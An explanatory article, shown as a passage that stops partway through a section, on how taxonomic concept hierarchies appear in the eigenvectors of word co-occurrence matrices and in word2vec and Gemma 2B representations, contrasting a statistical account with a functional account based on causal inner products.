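# Concept hierarchies in word co-occurrence spectra and language model representations

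## Taxonomies, word counts and word vectors

A taxonomy arranges concepts from the general to the specific, so that each lower concept is a kind of the one above it. In a small example, organism is at the top, plant and animal are beneath it, flower and tree are kinds of plant, and bird and fish are kinds of animal. Programs that process language represent each word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned from ordinary text. The programs aren't given the taxonomy, but the vectors reflect its structure at least in part. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) took vectors for these seven words from a simple word-embedding method and from the language model Gemma 2B, and computed the main directions along which the vectors differ. In both sets, one of the leading directions separated the plants from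 the animals, and weaker directions separated flower from tree and bird from fish.

Researchers disagree about what causes this pattern, and its extent is not obvious. Their disagreement involves a few ideas from linguistics and linear algebra.

### The "is-a" relation and WordNet

Linguists call the more general word of such a pair (bird) the hypernym and the more specific one (owl) the hyponym. The usual reference for these relations is WordNet, a hand-built database of English. It has a separate entry, called a synset, for each sense rather than each spelling. A synset lists the words that can express its sense, and "is-a" links run from it to more general synsets. The tree distance between two concepts is the number of links on the path between them. In the organism tree, bird is one link from animal, two from fish, three from plant and four from flower.

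Some synsets in WordNet's noun hierarchy have several parents (dog comes under both canine and domestic animal), so turning the hierarchy into a tree requires choices. Nava and Wyart gave each synset a single parent, the one that puts it deepest below the root, and broke ties alphabetically. They then dropped every concept whose word failed their filters (it had to be a single item in Gemma's vocabulary, for example) and joined the remaining concepts directly to their nearest remaining ancestors. That last step shortens some paths. Bird is one link from animal in the pruned tree, but vertebrate and chordate stand between them in the full database.

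Another difficulty is that word counts combine different senses of the same spelling, such as a tree in a forest and a tree in a diagram. For each sense, Nava and Wyart kept the word whose recorded uses most often have that sense, which left 11,735 sense-word pairs.

### Counting words that occur together

The simplest thing to measure in a text is which words occur near each other. The linguist Zellig Harris gave the reason for measuring this in 1954, when he proposed that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. To count, a researcher moves a window of, say, sixteen words on either side along the corpus and adds to the tally for "owl" and "bird" whenever both fall within it. Closer pairs often get more weight. Nava and Wyart, using English Wikipedia, weighted two words d positions apart by 16/d and did not count pairs that spanned two articles. Dividing each tally by the total gives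 P(i,j), the share of all pairs that consists of words i and j. Summing this over j gives P(i), the share of word i.

These shares mostly reflect how common the words are. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for that by comparing the observed share with the share that chance would produce:

PMI(i,j) = log [ P(i,j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

Suppose a corpus yields one million pairs, with "owl" as the first word in 1,000 of them and "bird" as the second word in 5,000 (these figures are invented). By chance, we would expect 1,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 5 pairs of "owl" with "bird". If the actual count is 40, eight times as many, the PMI is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.08. The table adds three more invented neighbours.

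| Second word | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs counted | Ratio | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 5 | 40 | 8 | 2.08 | 1.56 |
| river | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| treaty | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | −1.10 | −1.00 |
| invoice | 2 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −2 |

The last row shows the trouble with PMI. Most pairs of words in a large vocabulary never occur together, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A common repair replaces every negative value with zero (positive PMI), at the cost of treating a pair that avoids each other like a pair with no relation at all. The last column contains a different repair, the normalized co-occurrence matrix M*:

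M*(i,j) = [ P(i,j) − P(i)P(j) ] / ½ [ P(i,j) + P(i)P(j) ]

The numerator is the observed share minus the share expected by chance, and the denominator is the average of the two shares. The formula equals 2 tanh(PMI/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1. M* therefore ranks pairs in the same order as PMI but stays between −2 and 2. When the association is weak, as in the "river" row, the two measures are nearly equal.

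### Eigenvectors and Gram matrices

The values of M* for n words form a symmetric n-by-n matrix, since "owl" with "bird" has the same value as "bird" with "owl". An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of n numbers, one per word. Multiplying the list by the matrix gives back the same list times a constant, called the eigenvalue. The matrix has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, which together with their eigenvalues reproduce it exactly. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the matrix.

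Take four words and some convenient invented values: 1 for each word with itself, 0.6 for bird with fish and for flower with tree, and 0.2 for either animal with either plant. The eigenvectors are then these, one to a row:

| bird | fish | flower | tree | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.4 |

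The top row has the same value for all four words. The row with eigenvalue 1.2 separates animals from plants, and the two rows with eigenvalue 0.4 make the finer distinctions. Because those two rows share an eigenvalue, any rotation of them is equally valid, which matters when matching eigenvectors from real data one by one. Nava and Wyart prove that a similar pattern holds for a class of trees.

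Multiplying each row of the table by the square root of its eigenvalue turns the columns into word vectors. The vector for bird is (0.71, 0.55, 0.45, 0) and the vector for fish is (0.71, 0.55, −0.45, 0). The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. For bird and fish it is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is their entry in the original matrix. The matrix of inner products between all pairs in a set of vectors is called their Gram matrix, and here it equals the original matrix. Discarding the eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues gives vectors with fewer entries but loses detail. With only the top two rows, bird and fish have the same vector, but animals and plants still have different ones.

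Conversely, a researcher can start with any set of word vectors, compute their Gram matrix and take its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector lists the words' positions along one direction of variation, rescaled to unit length, and its eigenvalue is the sum of the squared positions before rescaling. Rotating all the vectors together leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so researchers can use it to compare vectors from quite different systems.

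Not every symmetric matrix can be a Gram matrix, however. For example, two words might often occur beside each other but show no tendency to recur near themselves, giving a matrix with 1 for the pair and 0 for each word with itself. Their vectors would need zero length and an inner product of 1, which is impossible. This matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1, but a Gram matrix can't have a negative eigenvalue because each of its eigenvalues is a sum of squares. An embedding in ordinary Euclidean space can therefore keep only the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. For real text, that excludes about half of them. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, built M* for a vocabulary of 10,000 words from Wikipedia and found 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues. They consider the loss harmless in practice,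 because a 200-dimensional embedding can keep at most the 200 largest anyway.

### From counts to embeddings

Word2vec, published by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues in 2013, learns word vectors step by step instead of computing eigenvectors. In its skip-gram version with negative sampling, each word has two vectors, one for when it is at the centre of a window and one for when it is a neighbour. Training adjusts them so that the inner product of a centre vector and a neighbour vector is high for pairs of words that occur together in the text and low for randomly drawn pairs. There are k random pairs for every real one.

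*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) derives the values at which the inner products would settle. In the part of the training objective that concerns a single pair, real occurrences push the inner product x up and random ones push it down. The two effects cancel when e to the power x equals the observed count divided by k times the chance count, so x = PMI − log k. For "owl" and "bird" in the invented corpus, with k = 5, this gives x = 2.08 − 1.61 = 0.47. Word2vec therefore implicitly factorizes a shifted PMI matrix, which means it approximates that matrix by the product of a table of word vectors and a table of neighbour vectors.

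The derivation assumes that each inner product can vary independently of the others, which requires vectors of very high dimension. Real embeddings have a few hundred dimensions for a vocabulary of many thousands of words, so they can only approximate the PMI matrix. Errors on frequent pairs increase the loss more than errors on rare ones, but the derivation does not determine which approximation training will find.

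Karkada and colleagues closed this gap for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced the training loss with a polynomial that matches it when inner products are small. They chose weights that stop frequent pairs from dominating, much as word2vec itself discards very common words at random. And they used one vector per word instead of two. With these changes the loss becomes, up to constants,

||WWᵀ − M*||²

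where W is the table of word vectors, WWᵀ is their Gram matrix, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. A standard theorem of linear algebra supplies the minimum. If the d largest eigenvalues of M* are not negative, the best vectors with d dimensions are its top d eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, as in the four-word example. (Any rotation of the solution is equally good.) Karkada and colleagues also derive the order in which training picks up the eigenvectors, much as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), had done for another kind of linear network.

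To test whether the modified method still resembles word2vec, Karkada and colleagues trained both on two billion words of Wikipedia, with 200 dimensions, and compared them on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". Word2vec got 68.0 percent right and the modified method 65.1, while factorizing M* directly, without training, gave 66.3. Factorizing PMI directly gave 8.4 percent, presumably because the huge negative values of rare pairs dominate the least-squares fit. Positive PMI gave 50.6. On two tests of word similarity, though, positive PMI did about as well as M*, so the main reasons to prefer M* are its analogy score and the closer match between its leading directions and those of word2vec.

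*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that this result changes somewhat for word2vec proper, which uses two vectors per word. From a suitable starting point, the Gram matrix of the word vectors becomes a version of M* in which the negative eigenvalues become positive instead of being dropped. From an arbitrary starting point, the loss determines the word vectors only up to a linear transformation, which can change the angles between them.

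The other caution is that the taxonomic pattern concerns a selected set of words. Over all 10,000 words, the leading directions reflect the topics of Wikipedia articles, and the words nearest the top three directions are personal names, terms of government and terms of location. Nava and Wyart therefore restrict the Gram matrix to the members of one tree before computing its eigenvectors.

### Vectors inside a language model

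A language model has a harder task than word2vec. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Karkada and colleagues (2025) describe the statistics behind this task as a table with one index for each position in the context, whereas word2vec needs only two. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the matrix analysis to a simplified model of next-token prediction, where concepts also emerge as principal components of the training statistics. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that no such theory yet covers the training of a full transformer, the standard design for language models. The evidence for a link between pair counts and the vectors of a real model therefore comes from measurement.

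A transformer contains three kinds of vectors. Each token has an input embedding, which is the starting vector at every position where the token appears. Each layer then uses the current vector at a position to compute an update and adds the update to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. The model takes the inner product of the final vector with each token's unembedding vector, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. Some models, including Gemma, use the same vectors as input embeddings and unembeddings.

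An unembedding vector is the same in every context, which makes it the natural counterpart of a word2vec vector. Gemma 2B has 256,128 of them, each with 2,048 entries. The residual stream varies with the context and the layer, so a researcher has to choose a prompt and a layer. Nava and Wyart entered a capitalized word on its own, such as "Animal", and read the vector at its last token in the middle layer. For the names of months, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues put each name in a short sentence, which helps distinguish the month May from the verb "may".

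Angles between unembedding vectors need some care. Suppose somebody stretched all of them along one axis and shrank the final residual-stream vectors along the same axis by the same factor. Every score, and so every probability, would stay as it was, yet the angles among the unembeddings would change. Whitening settles the matter by convention. It subtracts the mean vector μ of the whole vocabulary and then changes coordinates so that the vectors have equal variance in all directions and no correlations:

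ṽ = Σ^(−1/2) (v − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary's vectors. The effect on angles can be drastic. If the vocabulary has mean zero and spreads ten times as widely along the first axis as along the second, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) point almost the same way, with a cosine of 0.98. After whitening they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Any finding that two concepts have perpendicular directions is thus relative to a choice of coordinates, though Nava and Wyart report that their own conclusions hold with and without whitening.

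### Three accounts of the pattern

Nava and Wyart defend a statistical account, in which the tree appears in the vectors because words that are close in the taxonomy occur together more often, and training compresses those counts. Kiho Park and colleagues propose a functional account, in which the tree appears because of how a concept's direction must affect the text. A shift from bird to fish should not change the probability that the text concerns an animal, so the direction of that shift should be perpendicular to the direction for animal. On a third kind of account, perpendicular directions are the wrong way to represent a hierarchy, which should instead be represented by the inclusion of one concept's region in another's, by distance in a curved space, or by a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a nearest common generalization.

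## The statistical account: a tree in the word counts gives a tree in the eigenvectors

Nava and Wyart derive the eigenvectors of M*, and therefore the main directions of the word vectors, from the way co-occurrence declines with tree distance. The derivation doesn't depend on how a language model later uses those vectors. They write that a tree-like arrangement may well be useful to a model, but they don't think it arises because it is useful.

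### The assumption

Nava and Wyart write the share of pairs that consists of words i and j as

P(i,j) = P(i) P(j) [ C(dist(i,j)) + ε(i,j) ]

where dist(i,j) is the tree distance, C is some function of that distance, and ε collects everything about the pair that the distance does not explain. If we set ε aside, M* depends on distance alone:

M*(i,j) = f(dist(i,j)), with f = 2(C − 1)/(C + 1)

They call f the kernel and assume that it is positive and strictly decreasing, so even the most distant words in the tree occur together more often than chance predicts, and each additional link between two words weakens their association. The exponential f(d) = 1.967 exp(−1.235 d) fits their averages from Wikipedia well. The right-hand column below converts the fitted values back into ratios of observed to chance co-occurrence.

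| Tree distance | Example | f | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | 120 |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 |

This is a strong assumption. Bird is two links from its sibling fish and also two links from organism, so the theory gives both pairs the same value. Any real difference between the two pairs has to go into ε, which the theory treats as noise.

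### Why the eigenvectors follow the tree

The main results concern a perfect binary tree, in which every node above the bottom level has two children and all branches are equally long. Exchanging two sibling subtrees in this tree, such as everything under plant and everything under animal, does not change any distance. M* contains only distances, so the exchange does not change M* either.

When M* multiplies a list x with one number per word, the result at word i is the sum of f(dist(i,j)) x(j) over all words j. Suppose first that x has the same value for every word on a level: one value for organism, another for plant and animal, and a third for the four words at the bottom. At each distance, bird and flower have the same number of words from each level, so their results are equal. The same is true of any two words on the same level, so the product also has one value per level.

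Now let x be 1 for bird, −1 for fish and 0 for everything else. Flower is four links from both, so its result is f(4) − f(4) = 0. Animal is one link from both and organism is two links from both, so their results are also 0. Only bird and fish have nonzero results, f(0) − f(2) for bird and the negative of that for fish, so x is an eigenvector with eigenvalue f(0) − f(2).

The same cancellation happens higher in the tree. If x has opposite values on the plant and animal sides, the product is zero at organism and also has opposite values on the two sides. However, the multiplication can change the ratio between values at different levels, so plant and flower may need different values for x to be an eigenvector.

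Nava and Wyart conclude that each eigenvector of M* can be chosen from one of two families. A scaling mode has the same value for every word on a level, so it depends on a word's depth but not its branch. A split mode belongs to one node, has opposite values on the node's two child subtrees, and is zero everywhere else. A tree with L levels below the root has L + 1 scaling modes, and each node with h levels beneath it has h split modes. The organism tree therefore has 3 scaling modes, 2 split modes at organism, and 1 each at plant and animal. These 7 modes account for all the eigenvectors, since the tree has 7 words.

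### Why broad splits come first

The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric matrix M* is the maximum of xᵀM*x over all x of unit length. If all entries of M* are positive, an x with mixed signs can't reach this maximum, because removing its minus signs would increase xᵀM*x. The entries of the top eigenvector must therefore all have the same sign (part of the Perron-Frobenius theorem). Every split mode has both signs, so the top eigenvector is a scaling mode.

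For the splits at a given node, define a unit vector ψ(r) for each level r beneath the node. It has one positive value for all words at that level on one side, the opposite value for those on the other side, and zero elsewhere. The split modes of the node are combinations of these vectors, and the eigenvectors of a small matrix, the node's split block, give the proportions:

A(r,s) = ψ(r)ᵀ M* ψ(s) = 2^(−(r+s)/2) × [ sum of f over same-side pairs − sum of f over opposite-side pairs ]

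Each pair has one word from level r and one from level s, and the two sums have 2^(r+s−1) terms each. A path between opposite sides passes through the node, so its length is exactly r + s, while words on the same side are always closer. Because f decreases, the same-side sum is larger, so every entry of the block is positive. The Perron-Frobenius theorem therefore applies again, and the block's leading eigenvector combines all the ψ(r) with positive weights. The corresponding split mode has one sign throughout one subtree and the opposite sign throughout the other, separating plants from animals in the case of organism.

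The formula for A(r,s) does not depend on the height of the node's subtree, which only determines how many rows the block has. The block for a shorter subtree is therefore the upper-left corner of the block for a taller one. The corner's largest eigenvalue is the same maximum restricted to lists with zeros in the remaining places, and a restriction cannot raise a maximum. So the leading split of a taller subtree has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a shorter one. (Cauchy's interlacing theorem extends this to the other eigenvalues.) The root split therefore comes first, followed by the splits of its children and then those of its grandchildren.

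The corner argument works for any f, even one that rises with distance, so the order does not depend on the decay of co-occurrence. Without decay, however, the leading eigenvector of a split block could have one sign for plant and the opposite sign for flower and tree, and it would no longer separate the plants from the animals.

### A tree of seven words

The fitted kernel makes it possible to check all this by hand on the organism tree. The split block for organism has two rows, one for the level of plant and animal and one for the bottom level. Its entries are

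- A(1,1) = f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80
- A(1,2) = √2 [f(1) − f(3)] = 1.414 × (0.572 − 0.048) = 0.74
- A(2,2) = f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) = 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.028 = 2.11

The eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, here 3.91, and their product is the determinant, 1.80 × 2.11 − 0.74² = 3.25. The solutions are 2.71 and 1.20. The upper-left corner, 1.80, is by itself the split block for plant and for animal, so each of those nodes has a split mode with eigenvalue 1.80. The same kind of calculation for the scaling modes gives 3.47, 1.73 and 1.06. These are the complete eigenvectors:

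| Mode | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scaling | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 3.47 |
| organism split | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 | 2.71 |
| plant split | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| animal split | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.80 |
| scaling | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 1.73 |
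| organism split | 0 | 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| scaling | 0.50 | −0.53 | −0.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.06 |

As a check, the eigenvalues add up to 13.77, which matches the sum of the diagonal, 7 × 1.967, as it must for any matrix.

If the seven words were unrelated, all seven eigenvalues would be 1.967. Relations between the words raise some eigenvalues and lower others. The eigenvalue for the split between plants and animals is well above 1.967, while the one for the split between bird and fish is slightly below it, because the vectors of siblings differ less than those of unrelated words. The row with eigenvalue 1.20 shows why the theorem about order covers only the leading split of each node. This mode belongs to organism, the broadest node, but it contrasts plant with its own children and comes after both finer splits.

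The general theory doesn't settle where the scaling modes after the top one belong, but the exponential kernel narrows it down. The scaling block has a row and column for organism itself, which the organism split block lacks, and it adds the opposite-side pairs instead of subtracting them. With an exponential kernel, the value of an opposite-side pair is the product of one factor per side, since exp(−β(r+s)) = exp(−βr) exp(−βs). The difference between the blocks is then a matrix of rank one, so the eigenvalues of the scaling modes alternate with those of the root splits. The eigenvalues in the table alternate this way, starting with a scaling mode: 3.47, 2.71, 1.73, 1.20, 1.06.

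Where the scaling modes fall among the finer splits still depends on the tree and the kernel. In the seven-word tree, the scaling mode at 1.73 comes just after the splits of plant and animal. In a fifteen-word tree with the same kernel, the corresponding mode, at about 2.2, comes between the splits of the root's children (2.71) and those of its grandchildren (1.80). A kernel that falls quickly and then levels off can change the order even for seven words. With kernel values of 1, 0.3, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08 for distances 0 to 4, the scaling mode has eigenvalue 0.906, just ahead of the splits of plant and animal at 0.900. Coarse-to-fine order therefore applies only to the splits, and the leading eigenvectors of real data will have scaling modes scattered among the splits.

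### Equal eigenvalues and noise

Because the plant split and the animal split share an eigenvalue, another equally valid eigenvector is 0.5 for flower and bird and −0.5 for tree and fish. Someone who saw only this eigenvector might conclude that flowers belong with birds. Larger trees have more of these ties, since all nodes on a level have identical blocks. In a tree of fifteen words, the four lowest splits share one eigenvalue. Only the space that tied eigenvectors span together has a definite meaning, so Nava and Wyart compare whole spaces in their tests. Their measure, g(k), is the overlap between the spaces spanned by the top k predicted and top k measured eigenvectors.

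Real counts also contain ε. Noise breaks the ties, so that a measured matrix will have some particular mixture of the plant and animal splits, determined by accident. Stronger noise can rotate the top k eigenvectors out of their predicted space altogether. The Davis-Kahan theorem limits how far. In its original form it requires knowledge of the eigenvalues of both the ideal and the noisy matrix. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, found a version that needs only those of the ideal one. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives it in this form:

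sin Θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

Θ is the largest angle between the ideal and noisy spaces, E is the difference between the two matrices, and ‖E‖ is the greatest length E can give a unit vector. The denominator is the gap between the last eigenvalue inside the space and the first one outside it.

Nava and Wyart state the bound without the factor of 2. Without it, the bound can fail when eigenvectors are matched by rank, as they are in g(k). For example, if noise changes the matrix diag(1, 0) to diag(0.4, 0.6), the noise has size 0.6 and the gap is 1, so their version gives sin Θ ≤ 0.6. But the noise swaps the ranks of the two eigenvectors, so sin Θ is 1.

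The correction doesn't affect their qualitative point that noise does little harm when it is small compared with the gap. The size of the gaps is a bigger problem. For the top two eigenvectors of the seven-word tree, the gap is 2.71 − 1.80 = 0.91, and the bound guarantees an angle of at most 30 degrees if the noise is no larger than about 0.23. For the top four, which should contain all the clean splits, the gap is only 0.07, and the same guarantee requires noise below 0.02. If bird and fish occurred together as often as chance predicts, instead of 1.18 times as often, that pair alone would contribute noise of size 0.17. The bound describes the worst case, and the measured eigenvectors could be much closer to the ideal ones. But the theory alone can't guarantee that the finer splits will be recognizable in real data, so only measurement can show whether they are.

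### Other trees, and negative eigenvalues

Nava and Wyart extend the proofs to trees in which every node has s children. Telling a node's children apart takes s − 1 separate contrasts, so three children need two. All the contrasts share one eigenvalue, so no way of dividing three siblings is preferred. The order from broad to fine still holds. If the number of children varies between levels but not within them, the scaling and split modes stay separate, but the proof of the order does not cover this case.

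The argument fails for irregular trees. If we remove fish from the organism tree, the plant and animal sides no longer match, so exchanging them changes the distances. Multiplying the new matrix by a list with 1 for plant, flower and tree, −1 for animal and bird, and 0 for organism gives 2f(2) − f(2) = 0.17 at organism, where the full tree gave zero. The list is therefore no longer an eigenvector, and the separation of plants from animals begins to mix with depth.

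Real taxonomies are irregular nearly everywhere. Nava and Wyart propose to treat them as perturbations of a regular tree, but they don't derive how large the perturbation is, and their main tests use perfect binary trees sampled from WordNet. Their theorems therefore apply to regular pieces of the taxonomy and don't give the exact eigenvectors of the whole.

Negative eigenvalues require a smaller change to the argument. An exponential kernel on a tree has none, so in the ideal case word vectors can reproduce M* exactly. The real M* does have some, so Nava and Wyart assume that its entries are still a positive, decreasing function of tree distance after the components with negative eigenvalues are removed. The proofs apply to the remaining part without change.

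### Related theories for analogies, months and chords

The theory of hierarchies is one of several that derive the shape of word vectors from a regularity in the counts. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) modeled words that differ in independent yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not. Each attribute multiplies the chance of two words occurring together by its own factor. The logarithm in PMI turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute. Apart from a constant one, the eigenvectors of the PMI matrix are then combinations of the attributes, and a word's vector is a fixed part plus one contribution from each attribute, so king − man + woman = queen holds exactly. Factorizing the raw ratio P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j)) instead of its logarithm also produces eigenvectors that correspond to products of attributes,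 and analogies can get worse as the vectors gain dimensions.

Taxonomic distinctions aren't independent in this way. The distinction between royal and not royal gives every word in the model a positive or negative value, but the distinction between bird and fish applies only to animals, and its eigenvector is zero for flower and tree. Korchinski and colleagues therefore left hierarchical attributes as an open problem.

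In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues treated attributes that vary continuously. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, so shifting the whole calendar by a month leaves their part of M* nearly the same. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves around the year. The leading pair, a sine and a cosine with one cycle per year, share an eigenvalue, and plotting one against the other places the months on a circle. For years of history, which lie on a line with two ends, the same reasoning gives an open curve. The American states form something like a map. With an exponential kernel, the eigenvalue for a wave of frequency k is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²k²), where σ is the range of the decay, so slow waves have larger eigenvalues and come before fast ones, much as broad splits come before fine ones in a tree.

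Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, generalized the argument to any group of symmetries, provided the symmetries can map any word to any other. The word vectors then consist of the group's harmonics, its equivalent of sine waves. One of their examples is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Transposing all chords by the same interval, or turning them upside down, should leave the statistics about the same, and a matrix that fully obeys these symmetries accounts for 82 percent of the variation in M*. In their leading plane, the chord vectors form the circle of fifths, in which neighbouring chords are a fifth apart, and the average cosine between predicted and measured positions is 0.98. For 188 stars and constellations, the harmonics are those of a sphere, and Storan and colleagues found them in the internal vectors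 of five of the seven language models they examined.

A taxonomy doesn't meet their condition. Exchanging subtrees can move bird to the place of fish or flower but never to that of animal, because every exchange keeps a word on its level. The bottom level on its own does meet the condition. A matrix whose entries depend only on how far up two leaves have their nearest common ancestor is called ultrametric, and its eigenvectors are Haar wavelets. Each wavelet is constant and positive on one half of a subtree, constant and negative on the other half, and zero elsewhere. *Matched Generators for the Karhunen–Loève Transform* (2026) uses such matrices as an example, and *Common Covariance Geometry and Certification for Brownian Kernel Ladders* (2026) works out the eigenvalues for one of them. For that matrix, with n leaves, the 2^j nodes at level j all have the eigenvalue n/2^j − 1. With eight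 leaves, the eigenvalues are 7 once, 3 twice and 1 four times, so the coarser splits again have the larger eigenvalues.

Nava and Wyart add general words, such as animal and organism, to the analysis of the leaves. The division between plants and animals then occurs on several levels of the tree. Symmetry forces a split mode to have opposite values on the two sides, but it doesn't determine the relative values of plant and flower. The values of 0.45 and 0.39 in the table come from the fitted kernel. For months, by contrast, symmetry determines the waves completely, and the kernel determines only how large each one is. The prediction for a taxonomy therefore depends somewhat more on measured co-occurrence than the prediction for the calendar.

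### Removing the direct co-occurrences

All these theories begin with how often the words in question occur next to each other, but the geometry of analogies mostly remains when those co-occurrences are removed. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos reported in 2020 that analogies such as the one about king and queen survive when the training text contains no sentence with both members of a pair. Korchinski and colleagues set the corresponding entries of the Wikipedia matrix to zero and lost very little accuracy.

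Their model explains why. With d attributes there are 2^d words, and the important eigenvalues of the PMI matrix grow in proportion to that number. Deleting every pair that differs only in, say, gender changes one entry in each row, so the total change, measured by ‖E‖, is at most of the order of the square root of 2^d. For d = 8, the change is at most roughly 16 and the eigenvalues are roughly 256, up to constant factors, and the ratio between them grows with the vocabulary. All the remaining pairs of words still carry information about gender, and the eigenvectors combine it.

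Karkada and colleagues did the same with the calendar. They took M* for 25,000 words of Wikipedia, deleted all co-occurrences of one month with another, and computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months (except May, which they left out) still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the deleted values. The low dimension is essential because vectors that could reproduce M* exactly would also reproduce the zeros that had replaced the deleted entries. Vectors with fewer dimensions have to rely on patterns that many words share. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". A handful of such seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

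In the model that Karkada and colleagues use to explain this, each word becomes more or less common with the time of year. Words that peak in the same season therefore turn up together, without any direct interaction between them. How often two months co-occur is thus a result of seasonal variation that affects a large part of the vocabulary.

If taxonomies work in the same way, owl and bird have similar vectors mostly because both appear near words like "nest" and "feather", and much less because they appear near each other. Nava and Wyart's vectors could reflect these shared neighbors, since they computed 2,048 dimensions from the matrix for their whole vocabulary before they picked out the members of any tree. But their kernel alone does not imply the same robustness. In the seasonal model, the leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words. On a binary tree with the fitted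 kernel, the formulas for the split block imply that the root split's eigenvalue never exceeds about 5.2, however deep the tree, because co-occurrence falls off faster than the number of words increases. It would grow without limit if every node had twelve or more children. Robustness would therefore have to come from parts of the taxonomy where nodes have more children, or from words outside the taxonomy.

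Nava and Wyart do not report deleting the co-occurrences between words in the same taxonomy, although this would be easy to do with their matrix. If the splits disappeared, the direct counts in f(d) would be their cause. If the splits remained, the decay of f(d) would be another effect of the words that appear with both owl and bird, and the statistical account would need an explanation of why those shared words follow the tree.

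## The functional account: concept directions that can be moved without side effects

Nava and Wyart start with the text a model learns from, whereas Kiho Park and colleagues start with the text it produces. Park and colleagues ask what properties a concept's vector must have if adding it is to change that concept in the output and nothing else. They conclude that for concepts in a hierarchy, certain vectors must be perpendicular.

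### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models represent concepts as directions in their vector spaces. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three of them. In the first, the differences between paired words, such as queen − king and woman − man, all point the same way. In the second, a linear function of the context vector (the final residual-stream vector) reveals the concept, such as whether the next word will be French. In the third, adding a vector to the context vector changes the concept, for example making the model continue in French but on the same subject.

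The first two are closely linked. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so for a context vector ℓ and unembedding vectors g(y),

log [ P(y₁) / P(y₀) ] = ℓ · ( g(y₁) − g(y₀) )

If the word pairs for gender all differ in the same direction, the inner product of ℓ with that direction gives the odds of "queen" against "king", up to a scale factor for each pair.

In the third version, the direction that changes only gender can differ from the direction in which the gendered words differ. Suppose that queen − king is (1, 0) and that roi − king, the step from English to French, is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the context vector makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but it also makes "roi" more likely relative to "king". Adding (1, −1) changes only gender, because its inner product is 1 with the gender difference and 0 with the language difference. The two directions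 would coincide in coordinates that made the gender and language differences perpendicular.

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely, as gender and language do in king, queen, roi and reine. A causal inner product is one that makes the word differences of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Training doesn't supply it, because many coordinate systems give the same probabilities. They therefore add an assumption about the vocabulary: if we draw a word at random, its language tells us very little about its gender. Whitening turns this assumption into geometry. Whitened vectors have the identity as their covariance matrix, so for any two vectors a and b,

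Cov(a·g, b·g) = aᵀ Cov(g) b = a·b

where the covariance is over random words of the vocabulary. If the inner products of words with the gender vector and with the language vector are uncorrelated, the two vectors are perpendicular.

Whitening isn't the only solution, because stretching the space along the directions of separable concepts keeps those directions perpendicular but changes other angles. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing among the solutions and use whitening because it is simple. The choice matters for a taxonomy. A word can't name a mammal without naming an animal, so animal and mammal are not separable, and the angle between their directions can depend on which solution is used.

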